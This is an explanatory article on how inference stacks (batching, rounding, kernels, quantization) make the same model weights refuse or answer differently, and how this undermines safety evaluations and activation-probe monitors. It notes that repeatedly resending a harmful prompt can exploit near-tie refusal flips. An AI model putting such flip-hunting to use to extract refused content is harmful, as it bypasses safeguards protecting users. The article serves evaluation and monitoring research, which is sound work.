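# How inference infrastructure changes model behaviour, and how far safety evaluations can be trusted

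## From trained weights to served text: what a safety evaluation tests

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each possible continuation is, and the developer then freezes them and deploys the model. Running the trained model to produce text is called inference. Besides the weights, inference needs code to format the user's message, code to share a machine among many users, arithmetic routines for particular chips, a rule for picking words, and the chips themselves. The serving stack is all the software and hardware between a user's request and the text returned.

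Before a model is released, developers and outside testers run safety evaluations, which check, among other things, whether it refuses to help with dangerous requests. The serving stack and settings used for these tests are the tested configuration. The exact stack and settings that handle real traffic are the deployed configuration. Where the two differ, the same weights can produce different text, and the model may answer a prompt it refused in testing, or refuse one it answered. Such a change is a refusal flip. How far a passed evaluation can be trusted depends on how often flips happen, what causes them and whether anyone would notice.

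### The path of a request

Suppose a user types "How do I kill a Python process?" into a chat window. The question is harmless (a Python process is a running program), but it is worded like a violent request, so a cautious model might answer or refuse.

Before the model receives a user's message, the server applies a chat template, which joins the messages of a conversation into one text and uses special control tokens to mark who wrote each. The operator can also put a system message in front, with directions on how the model should act. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models, gives the example of two chat models that share a base model but use different control tokens. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong tokens. Even if the template only leaves off the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue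 the user's message instead of replying to it.

A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the chunks in which a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a token of English text averages about four characters, and "ChatGPT is great!" is six tokens.

A service runs many copies of a popular model, and a router sends each request to one of them. In vLLM, an open-source serving program, the router multiplies each copy's number of waiting requests by four, adds the number already running, and chooses the copy with the lowest total (Gordic, *Inside vLLM*). The user can't choose the copy or see which one was chosen. The copy then handles the request in two phases. Prefill processes the prompt and produces the first token of the reply, and decode produces the rest, typically one token at a time. Some services run both phases on one machine, while others give each phase its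 own pool of machines and send the intermediate results between them over the network (*Vesta*, 2026).

A busy service does this for many users at once. To produce a single token, an accelerator (a chip built for large parallel calculations, such as a GPU or TPU) has to read the entire model from memory, and doing so for only one request wastes capacity. The scheduler therefore groups requests into a batch, which the accelerator processes together, reading the weights once for all of them. Under continuous batching, which *GAUSS* (2026) describes, finished requests can leave the batch and waiting ones can join after each token. The other requests in the batch with the Python question can therefore change many times before its answer is complete.

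The batch next goes through the forward pass, the calculation that takes in tokens and outputs scores for the next one. The forward pass is a long series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one numerical operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Many kernels come from separate libraries, and *LLM-Emu* (2026) places the serving program between the network interface above it and kernel libraries such as FlashAttention below. In vLLM, all the requests in a batch lie end to end in one long sequence, and masks restrict each request to its own tokens, so the text of one request cannot leak into the answer to another. Other requests can still slightly affect the answer, because many kernels add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch, and the computer rounds as it adds. A batch-invariant kernel removes that dependence, so a request gets bit-identical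 results whatever else is in the batch.

Out of the forward pass come the logits, one score for each token the model could produce next. Sampling is the step that picks one. With logits z and a temperature T, token i has probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and the sampler draws at random in those proportions. Imagine that only two openings are in play for the Python question: "To", which begins an answer, with a logit of 5, and "Sorry", with a logit of 3. At a temperature of 1 the answer has a probability of 0.88 and the refusal 0.12. At a temperature of 0.5 the figures are 0.98 and 0.02, and at zero the sampler always takes the top token. Two further settings trim the list before the draw. Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A service may also subtract from the logits of tokens that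 the reply already contains, or rule out every token that would break a format such as JSON. The first few tokens carry special weight, because the model reads its own output as it goes: a reply that opens with "Sorry" will usually continue as a refusal.

The stack adds the new token to the sequence and begins the next step. It keeps intermediate results (keys and values) for the tokens it has already processed in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of sixteen tokens by default. Gordic explains that if a new request opens with the same tokens as an earlier one, such as an identical system message, vLLM can reuse the earlier blocks, so part of the calculation behind one user's answer may come from another user's request. *Vesta* reports that a single request of 64,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes of cache on the Hy3 model, and operators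 move cached data between several kinds of memory to make room.

Generation ends when the model produces an end marker, the reply reaches its length limit, or the output contains a stop phrase set by the caller. The stack turns the tokens into text and returns it.

### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation gives a model a set of prompts and scores its replies. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. Testers also try jailbreaks, prompts written to get round the model's training to refuse, and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harmful content. A model that declined everything would score perfectly on both measures but be useless, so testers also count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts like the Python question. Some developers prefer a broader measure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's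 safety document for that model, reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the reply nor the model's actions break company policy.

Evaluations usually produce too many replies for people to read, so a second language model, called a judge, often grades them. One judge in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) returns "yes" if the reply gives harmful, actionable help with the request, and "no" if it refuses, redirects or stays too vague. Another judge in the paper sorts replies into answers and refusals, and counts a reply that declines but then supplies the content as an answer. A refusal is scored as correct on a harmful prompt and as an error on a harmless one. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a more detailed rubric that records whether the model refused and rates how convincing its reply was from one to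 five.

A model's safety score depends on which judge marks its replies. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that judges agree closely about over-refusal but much less about whether a borderline reply amounts to harmful help. The judge is itself a language model on a serving stack, so its marking can vary between runs, and two runs of the same test can give different scores even when the model under test hasn't changed.

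Testers' records of the serving stack mostly show what they requested. NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to save full logs together with the model version, provider, test code version, sampling settings, prompt templates and scoring setup, plus any serving details they know. The guidance covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but nothing in this advice is specific to capability. Software records some of this information automatically. The log format described in *Eval Logs*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, has fields for the task, model, time, generation settings, and each input and output.

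Someone who tests a model over the network cannot log the batch, the kernels or the condition of the chip, because those stay on the provider's side. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a partial substitute, a "system fingerprint" code that is returned with each reply and represents the backend configuration. A new code means that outputs may change, but replies can occasionally differ even when the fingerprint, the prompt and every setting match.

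Testers also choose their configuration deliberately, and not always to match what users get. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, where the model does the least working-out before it replies, because most usage happens there. It tests capabilities at the highest setting. OpenAI also ran its main safety benchmarks and jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in production. This is a sensible way to learn about the model itself, but the public does not use that configuration.

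### One set of weights, many configurations

A compact way to put the problem is to write a model's behaviour as

P(y | x; w, c)

the probability of reply y to conversation x, given weights w and configuration c. Everything on the request's path apart from the conversation and the weights belongs to c: the template and system message, the number formats, the kernels, the sampling settings, the cached data, the chip, and the other requests in the batch. Since a reply comes out token by token, the probability is a product over its tokens,

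P(y | x; w, c) = Πₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; w, c)

and a small shift in an early factor can change everything after it. Strictly speaking c may vary even within a single reply, because the batch does, so c has to stand for the whole run of conditions from first token to last.

Training sets w. A safety evaluation holds w fixed and estimates, over some set of prompts, a quantity such as the refusal rate R(c₀), where c₀ is the tested configuration. Users on the live service meet something else. If a fraction q(c) of traffic runs under each configuration c, then the refusal rate for the same prompts in deployment is

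Σ q(c) R(c)

with the sum over every configuration in use. The evaluation supplies one value of R. Nothing in the formula makes the others equal to it, and the case for treating them as equal has to rest on evidence about the stack.

At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can get different replies under the same configuration, so a single flip does not show that c changed the probabilities. Averages can also hide real changes. Suppose the refusal rate on harmful prompts is 99% on most of a service, but 50% on a faulty machine that handles 1% of the traffic. The overall rate is then 98.5%, a drop of half a point that a test of ordinary size would probably miss. Yet anyone whose harmful request reaches that machine has a 50% chance of getting an answer. Flips can also cancel out. If ten prompts change from refused to answered and ten others change from answered to refused, R stays the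 same. A comparison of two configurations therefore needs a paired test, which runs the same prompts under both and compares the results prompt by prompt.

### Four sources of difference

Configurations come apart for four kinds of reason, which differ in when they act and whom they touch.

| Source of difference | Constant or intermittent | Traffic it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Constant until the operator's next change | All, or the share that the operator moves over |
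| Ordinary numerical variation | Intermittent, rising and falling with load | Potentially all, with a visible effect on only some replies |
| Software fault | Constant, or present only under some triggering condition | All, or only requests that meet the condition |
| Hardware fault | A single event, or a recurring error in a defective chip | Only requests that use the affected hardware |

The main example of an intended change is quantization, which stores or computes a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. Changing the default temperature or system message is another. The operator knows about such a change and can repeat the safety evaluation before making it. Customers may not know about it, and NAAIMES cautions that different providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

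Numerical results can vary without anyone making a mistake. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause is that batch size depends on how many people are using the service, and batch size affects rounding. The server's forward pass would return identical results if it received an identical set of requests. But no user controls the other requests, so each user sees results vary, even at a temperature of zero. Changing the chip or software version also alters the rounding, but does so the same way on every run.

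Software faults are harder to generalise about because how many requests they affect depends on where in the path they occur. A mistake in the chat template affects every conversation that uses it. Faulty reuse of cached blocks affects only requests that share an opening with an earlier one, and a bad setting on one group of servers affects only the people routed there. NAAIMES lists engine bugs, template errors, quantization and configuration changes by the provider as problems that can degrade a served model while barely changing its aggregate scores.

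That list omits hardware faults. An accelerator can return a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption (SDC). One cause is a soft error, a one-off bit flip in healthy hardware, from radiation for example, which leaves nothing for a later test to find. Another is a defective chip, which may go wrong only for certain operations or at certain temperatures and stays in service until somebody identifies it. Rerunning the safety evaluation is a poor way to find one. If one machine in a thousand is defective and the router spreads requests evenly, a rerun of 500 prompts has about a 61% chance of never reaching that machine.

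## Rounding and batching: why the same prompt can be refused once and answered once

The rounding errors that vary with the batch are tiny, and with most prompts they make no visible difference. But occasionally they lead the model to pick a different word, and once in a while that word turns an answer into a refusal.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractions in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, 23 of which hold its digits (the mantissa). FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits. FP16 uses 10 of them for the mantissa and BF16 uses only 7, which lets BF16 represent a wider range of very large and very small numbers. BF16 is a common choice for serving models.

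With so few digits, BF16 can represent every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 only the even ones. The number 257 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Hence

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first line, rounding removes each 1 as soon as it is added to the total. In the second, the ones are added together before the large number is included, and their sum is large enough to affect the rounded result.

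Many real kernels reduce this problem by keeping the running total of BF16 inputs in FP32 and rounding to BF16 once at the end, which gives 258 in either order. The order can still matter because FP32 also rounds. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the FP32 total of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 differs in its last bits when the order changes. If a total lies close to the boundary between two BF16 numbers, such a difference can change which one the kernel rounds it to, and the next layer of the model then starts from inputs a full BF16 step apart. Long sums create many opportunities for such differences. Thinking Machines used Python's 64-bit arithmetic to add eight numbers whose true total is zero in 10,000 random orders, and obtained 102 different totals.

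### How other people's requests change the order

The kernels in a model's forward pass add numbers in a fixed order for inputs of a given shape. Batch size is part of the shape, so the order can change when the batch size does. People often attribute varying output instead to a race between processor cores, in which thousands of calculations finish in an unpredictable order and the kernel adds each result as it arrives. Thinking Machines tested this explanation by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit.

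A GPU is fast only when all its cores have work, so a kernel divides up the same sum differently depending on how much other work there is. This affects three operations.

Normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, using the average of their squares. With a large batch, the kernel can give each token to one core, which adds up that token's squares in order. If a small batch has fewer tokens than the GPU has cores, a fast kernel splits each list among several cores and then adds their partial sums. This changes how the additions are grouped, like moving the brackets in the example above.

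A matrix multiplication kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output cut into 128 by 128 tiles makes only 64 tiles, too few to fill a large GPU. To use more cores, the kernel can split up the sums that produce each tile. It may also switch to another hardware instruction when the batch is small, and different instructions can add numbers in different orders.

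Attention, the operation that lets a token draw on earlier ones, sums over everything already in the KV cache. During decode each request typically contributes one new token, so unless the batch is very large, the kernel has to split the cache into sections to keep the cores busy. The number of sections usually depends on the rest of the workload. The way keys are grouped can also depend on the request's own history on the server. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request that prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50 can group its keys differently from one that prefills all 150.

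Batch-invariant kernels alone do not guarantee that a prompt gets the same output in every batch, because the serving program also selects which kernel to run based on the batch. Xin and colleagues found that nobody can tell from the source code which of these choices leave the output unchanged. On one model, two tile widths of the same attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 output probabilities. On another, 18 settings of a different kernel agreed bit for bit.

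The logits shift slightly with traffic because load sets the batch size. Thinking Machines notes that this would also happen on CPUs and TPUs.

A test for this effect can easily miss it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model alone and in batches of several sizes. With sequences of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of steps, but a batch of 32 never did. With sequences of 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect. Someone who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the stack was batch-invariant.

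### When a small error changes the text

Sampling at a temperature of zero is also called greedy decoding. Call the leading token a and the runner-up b, with logits z_a and z_b, and let the gap be g = z_a − z_b. Another configuration adds small errors e_a and e_b. The runner-up overtakes the leader only if

z_b + e_b > z_a + e_a

which is the same as

e_b − e_a > g

An error that raises both logits equally therefore doesn't change which token ranks higher. If no logit moves by more than ε, the two errors can differ by at most 2ε, so the top token stays the same at every step where the gap is above 2ε. Lower-ranked tokens have larger gaps, so they need larger errors to overtake the top token.

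In the Python example of the previous section, "To" led "Sorry" by 2, a gap far too large for ordinary rounding to reverse. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how small the gap has to be for the top token to change. They ran 32,640 steps of the Qwen model in FP16, with each sequence first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%, all of them among the 1,405 steps where the gap was under 0.05. With only two possible tokens, a gap of 0.05 would mean probabilities of about 51% and 49%. Running each sequence alone twice as a control produced no changes, so batching caused the changes.

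The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring logit values are 0.0625 apart in BF16 and 0.0078 apart in FP16. When the same researchers repeated the test in each format, the top token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32. Coarse rounding also produces exact ties between logits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on 100 maths problems, using a small model. The output differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two BF16 logits were exactly equal at the decisive step.

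Once a token has changed, the gap condition no longer guarantees that the rest of the reply will match, because the two configurations are then continuing different texts. The chance of a first change also grows with the length of the reply. If 0.19% of steps changed independently, a 300-token reply would have a 43% chance of at least one change. Most changes would be harmless, such as a synonym or a different phrasing. The reply switches between refusing and answering only if the changed token itself decides between the two, or if an early change alters the text in a way that leads to a different decision later.

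At temperatures above zero, there is no sharp threshold. If two candidate tokens are separated by a gap g, the more likely one has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). A small change δ in the gap moves p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is never more than δ/4, so an error of 0.05 shifts the probability by at most 1.25 percentage points. The shift is largest when the tokens are equally likely and shrinks as one becomes more likely, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also describes. Someone chatting with the model would never notice, because the sampler draws at random anyway. But an evaluator who fixes the random seed to make a run repeatable may notice, because the same random draw will occasionally select a different token.

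### How far whole replies drift

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

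Reasoning models diverge more because they write out long working before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran two such models and two ordinary ones under greedy decoding in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model ran in BF16, its text diverged between configurations on over 90% of the problems in a 500-question maths set, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across configurations, and the length of its replies varied by about 9,000 tokens. Much of the variation in accuracy is due to the test's small size, since it has 30 problems and a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the 500-question set, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

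In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Even the lead of nearly six percentage points in the first run corresponds to a logit gap of only about 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, so their figures do not isolate the effect of batching. Xin and colleagues varied only the load. They tested Qwen3-30B on the 1,319 maths problems of the GSM8K test at three levels of traffic, using the SGLang serving program in its standard mode. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, while accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16. Most changes in wording therefore did not change the answer, and those that did nearly cancelled out in the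 score. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, found similar hidden changes in language models that generate text by diffusion.

### Batch-invariant kernels and what they cost

A batch-invariant kernel always divides each sum the same way. For normalization, it can keep each token on one core even when other cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, it can use one tile size and one instruction for every shape, which made Thinking Machines' version about 20% slower than the standard library. Attention is harder, because leaving the cache undivided would be very slow in long conversations. The kernel instead fixes the size of the sections and lets their number vary, so a cache of 1,000 tokens always splits into three sections of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the GPU is doing.

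The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes that keep batching from changing a model's output. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a mode that operators switch on with an environment variable. It is still in beta, and the models tested range from small Qwen models to DeepSeek-V3. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, also off by default. It also works at temperatures above zero, because the caller can set the seed used for random sampling, repeating it to get the same reply or changing it to get a different one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that, with 50 trials per test, normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs where deterministic mode produced one.

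Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. They come from different models, GPUs and workloads, so the rows of the table below are only roughly comparable. Two of the entries are research systems that try to avoid most of the slowdown. Detent, Xin and colleagues' system, keeps the fast kernels and holds constant the few batch-dependent values that the serving program uses to choose between them. *BlockLock* (2026) does not change the arithmetic and keeps the shape of the batch constant.

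| Method | Measured by | Cost relative to the normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, 2025 | Thinking Machines | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short replies |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | LMSYS | 34% slower on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency per token |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 2.83 to 10.3 times the latency per token |
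| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | *BlockLock* | More than twice the latency |
| Constant batch shape in vLLM | *BlockLock* | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency |
| Detent, tuned for each load | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency per token |

The highest of these figures overstate the usual slowdown because they include overloaded runs in which the queue kept growing. When Xin and colleagues retested at loads that each mode could sustain, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in two cases. *CoRun* (2026) uses the same kind of method as *BlockLock*. It pads each batch to a fixed shape, so that a request is processed by the same kernels however many other requests are in the batch.

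A mode that doubles latency is hard to justify for a public service, and it can slow down users who don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with ten ordinary requests in progress. When an eleventh arrived that needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to move to the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%. The paper gives this kind of slowdown as the reason operators mostly confine such modes to debugging and verification, and LMSYS recommended its own mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Slowdown is a considerably weaker objection to the newer systems, but an operator has to set Detent up for each deployment and retune it when traffic changes.

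Other remedies have drawbacks too. Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to FP32 just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of examples diverged. Du and colleagues recompute only the last layer in FP32, and only at steps where the top logits nearly tie. That brought BF16 and FP16 output closer together for less than 4% extra latency, but the benefit vanished at batch sizes of eight and above. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to keep its top two logits further apart, which cut token changes by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Because this training changes the weights, the resulting model would also need its own safety evaluation.

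Batch invariance only guarantees that, on one deployment, the other requests in a batch don't change a prompt's output. Large models run across several accelerators, each holding part of every layer, and changing the number of accelerators changes how the partial sums combine. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that batch-invariant kernels alone do not remove this source of variation. A model tested on four GPUs and served on eight can therefore give different outputs even with the deterministic mode on in both places.

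A tester who runs a safety evaluation in the deterministic mode gets a score that anyone with the same setup can reproduce, which is valuable when a result is disputed. But if the public service runs with ordinary kernels, the score describes a configuration that no user encounters, and the service's responses can still vary for the same prompt.

### What batching does to refusals

Maths answers are only an indirect guide to refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured safety behaviour directly, in four linked studies at a temperature of zero. The safety prompts included harmful instructions, jailbreaks and questions that test for social bias, so a changed safety label does not always mean that the model switched between refusing and answering. Kadadekar also ran ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control,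 to check whether batching affects safety outputs more than other outputs.

Study A ran 31,410 scored trials on three small models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with batches of up to 32. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. In a smaller replication, on prompts chosen because they seemed sensitive, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42% respectively. Because requests that arrive together do not necessarily run together, Kadadekar also sent the server explicit batches, and 0.80% of safety labels changed.

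These rates came from automatic scoring, and much of the apparent effect was scoring error. A reviewer read 63 of the candidate changes and found that only 17 were real changes of behaviour. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. Correcting for this lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%, which is less than one changed result on a safety evaluation of 500 prompts, so the headline refusal rate would barely move. The corrected rate is uncertain because only one person did the review, and they read only flagged cases, so they could not find changes that the scorer had missed.

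Study B tested whether the pattern held more widely, using 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed about as often as capability labels (the ratio was 0.94), so the imbalance in Study A does not hold generally. Rates of change ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The type of alignment training did not predict a model's rate, though 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. How often a model's output changed at all predicted the rate much better, with a correlation of 0.91. Study B relied on automatic pattern matching without the human review that had removed nearly three quarters of the candidates in Study A, so the 2.39% may well be too high. The correlation may also be inflated, since a model that rewords its replies more often gives the scorer more opportunities to mislabel one.

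The direction of the changes matters for safety, and the studies disagree about it. Study B counted 159 changes from answering to refusing and 81 from refusing to answering, a net move toward caution. Study C held the batch size at eight, varied the other requests in the batch, and found that 28 of the 31 changes with a clear direction were toward the unsafe reply (95% confidence interval 75% to 97%). But 31 is a small number, and the conditions Kadadekar pooled may have shared prompts, in which case the changes were not fully independent. At most, these results seem to show that the direction depends on the model and the prompts.

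Study C found no overall effect of the neighbouring requests on safety, but it would have missed an effect as large as the one in Study A. It could reliably detect only a shift of 4.7 percentage points or more, about thirty times the corrected rate from Study A. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

The best evidence that rounding is the cause comes from Study D. Kadadekar took 55 cases that had changed in Study A and ran them on one H100 GPU, once with vLLM's ordinary kernels and once in its batch-invariant mode. The ordinary kernels reproduced 22 label changes, all on safety prompts. In batch-invariant mode, no labels or text changed. If the two modes were equally prone to changes, the chance that all 22 would occur in the same mode would be about one in two million. On this stack, a difference in the arithmetic was therefore enough to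 flip a safety label. The test doesn't measure how common such changes are, because the 55 cases were chosen for being unstable.

It is not known whether these rates carry over to the largest commercial models. Larger models might favour one response to a harmful request more strongly, which would leave fewer near-ties, but many of them also reason at length before they reply, so an early change can affect more of the text that follows. Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models, clusters that split a model over many accelerators, or sampling at temperatures above zero. Estimates differ even for greedy decoding. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), using its own measure, reports a flip rate of 7.8% at a temperature of zero and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. The later section on how far a test result carries over covers how many prompts a tester needs to measure a rate as low as 0.16%.

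A low average is also less reassuring when someone keeps trying. Suppose a harmful prompt produces a near-tie between refusing and answering, and gets an answer 8 times in 1,000, the same split as in the Feynman replies. A person who sends it 100 times, with a fresh mix of other requests each time, has a 55% chance of getting at least one answer. Repeated attempts already work this way on services that sample at an ordinary temperature, so rounding adds little risk there. It matters more where an operator has set the temperature to zero, believing that a prompt refused once will always be refused.

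### Monitors that read the model's internal state

Some developers supplement refusals with activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal numbers for signs of misuse or deception. A probe adds very little computation, because the model already produces those numbers. But developers usually train a probe under one configuration and then run it under whatever batch size and number format the service uses, so the same rounding could change what it flags.

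Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared their verdicts, case by case, across three batch sizes and three number formats. Verdicts changed in only 0.076% of cases (about one in 1,300) when the probes read the end of the user's prompt, but in 2.8% of cases when they read the twentieth token of the model's reply.

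The probe itself was stable. Where two runs had generated the same tokens, at most 0.15% of verdicts changed, even late in the reply. The figure rose to 12.9% where the tokens had diverged, because the probe was then classifying different text. In FP32, changing only the batch size caused no tokens to diverge and changed none of the 201,960 verdicts.

The logit gap explains why the model is so much more fragile than the probe. In BF16, changing the batch size altered 0.14% of the probes' verdicts on the prompt, but 2.1% of the replies' first tokens. By the twentieth token, a quarter of the replies differed. A probe chooses between two classes that are usually well separated, while the model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two often have similar logits.

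Overall accuracy again changed little. At the twentieth token it moved by only 0.31 points, although 2.8% of verdicts changed, because about as many changed in one direction as in the other. A service that halts a reply when a probe raises an alarm would gain roughly as many false alarms as it lost detections, and which users were affected would depend partly on the traffic at the time. A monitor that reads only the prompt avoids nearly all of this variation, but it cannot catch a reply that later turns harmful. Verdicts may change more often in real safety monitors. The probes in the study classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or non-spam, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to this variation because they have to work on harder cases with very few false alarms.

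## Quantization: storing weights and caches in fewer bits

Quantization deliberately changes a model's arithmetic to save a lot of memory, and its effects are far larger than the accidental ones from batching, which are usually too small to matter. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model that takes up 54 gigabytes in BF16 and 17 in a popular 4-bit format. The smaller copy fits on cheaper hardware and often runs faster. But if the developer ran the safety evaluation on the 16-bit weights and users get the 4-bit copy, the evaluation did not cover the model they are using.

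### How the rounding works

In uniform quantization, each number in a group becomes a whole number times a shared step size, the scale. With scale s, the quantizer stores a weight w as

q = round(w / s)

and the model later computes with

ŵ = s × q

Suppose the weights are 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, and the scale is 0.1. Dividing by the scale gives 7, −3.1, 1.2 and 0.4, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. The model therefore computes with 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. No weight changes by more than 0.05, half the scale, but the smallest becomes 0. If every input is 1, the weighted sum falls from 0.55 to 0.5.

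The number of bits limits how many whole numbers are available. Four bits allow 16 values, and a symmetric scheme uses those from −7 to 7, so the scale must be at least the largest weight divided by 7, which here is 0.1. A common variant stretches the grid from the smallest number in the group to the largest, with the scale

s = (x_max − x_min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

for b bits, plus an offset that lines the grid up with x_min. Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the number of steps from 255 to 15, so each step is 17 times as wide.

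Because the largest number in a group determines the scale, one extreme value (an outlier) can make the rounding much coarser for the rest. Suppose we add a fifth weight of 7.0 to the example. The scale rises to 1, and the original four weights round to 1, 0, 0 and 0. Language models have outliers, especially in their activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. Engineers reduce the rounding error by giving smaller groups their own scales, by leaving the outliers in 16 bits, or by rotating the data mathematically so that an extreme value spreads over many positions before rounding.

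Another option is a floating-point format, whose steps are narrow for small numbers and wide for large ones. The two main versions of FP8 are E4M3, which has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2, which has 5 and 2. E5M2 covers a wider range but is very coarse. From 1 up to but not including 2, it can represent only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format for Nvidia chips.

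### What to quantize, and when

Most operators use post-training quantization, which starts from the finished model. The simplest methods only round the weights. GPTQ rounds them in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. AWQ rescales the weights that multiply large activations, so that rounding them causes less error. Methods like these need calibration data, which is sample text that the quantizer runs through the model to determine which values matter. GGUF, the file format of the llama.cpp program, offers precisions from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, where the digit is roughly the number of bits per weight.

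Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the model trains, so the weights adapt to it. Some post-training methods finish with a short round of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). In both cases the deployed weights differ from the tested ones by more than rounding, and the training data can also change the model's behaviour.

Static quantization fixes the scales for activations in advance from calibration data, while dynamic quantization computes them as the model runs.

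The KV cache is a separate decision. An operator can leave every weight in 16 bits and quantize only the cached keys and values, which is attractive because the cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users, while the weights stay the same size. In vLLM this is a configuration setting. The weight file does not change, so someone who compares the deployed file with the tested one will find no difference. (Software bugs can also corrupt a cache, but quantization alters it even when everything works as intended.)

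### How many answers change

The previous section showed that answers can change without quantization, so a fair test has to measure both effects. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured them on the same 2,400 questions, using two models that pick one answer from a fixed list. Restarting the server, changing the serving program, changing the batch size or swapping a kernel altered between 0 and 0.92% of answers. Quantizing to 8 bits altered 0.88% to 2.12%, and quantizing to 4 bits altered 3.50% to 5.79%. The 4-bit effect was clearly larger than that of any non-quantization change, while the 8-bit effect sometimes overlapped with the largest of them.

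Almost none of this appeared in the accuracy scores. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit copy of the 27-billion-parameter model gave six fewer correct answers than the original, but 436 answers had become worse and 430 had become better. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already found such cancellation in compressed models and proposed counting changed answers ("flips"), which is now common practice. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found 265 changed answers out of 9,000 in 4-bit models that answer questions about images, again with nearly constant accuracy.

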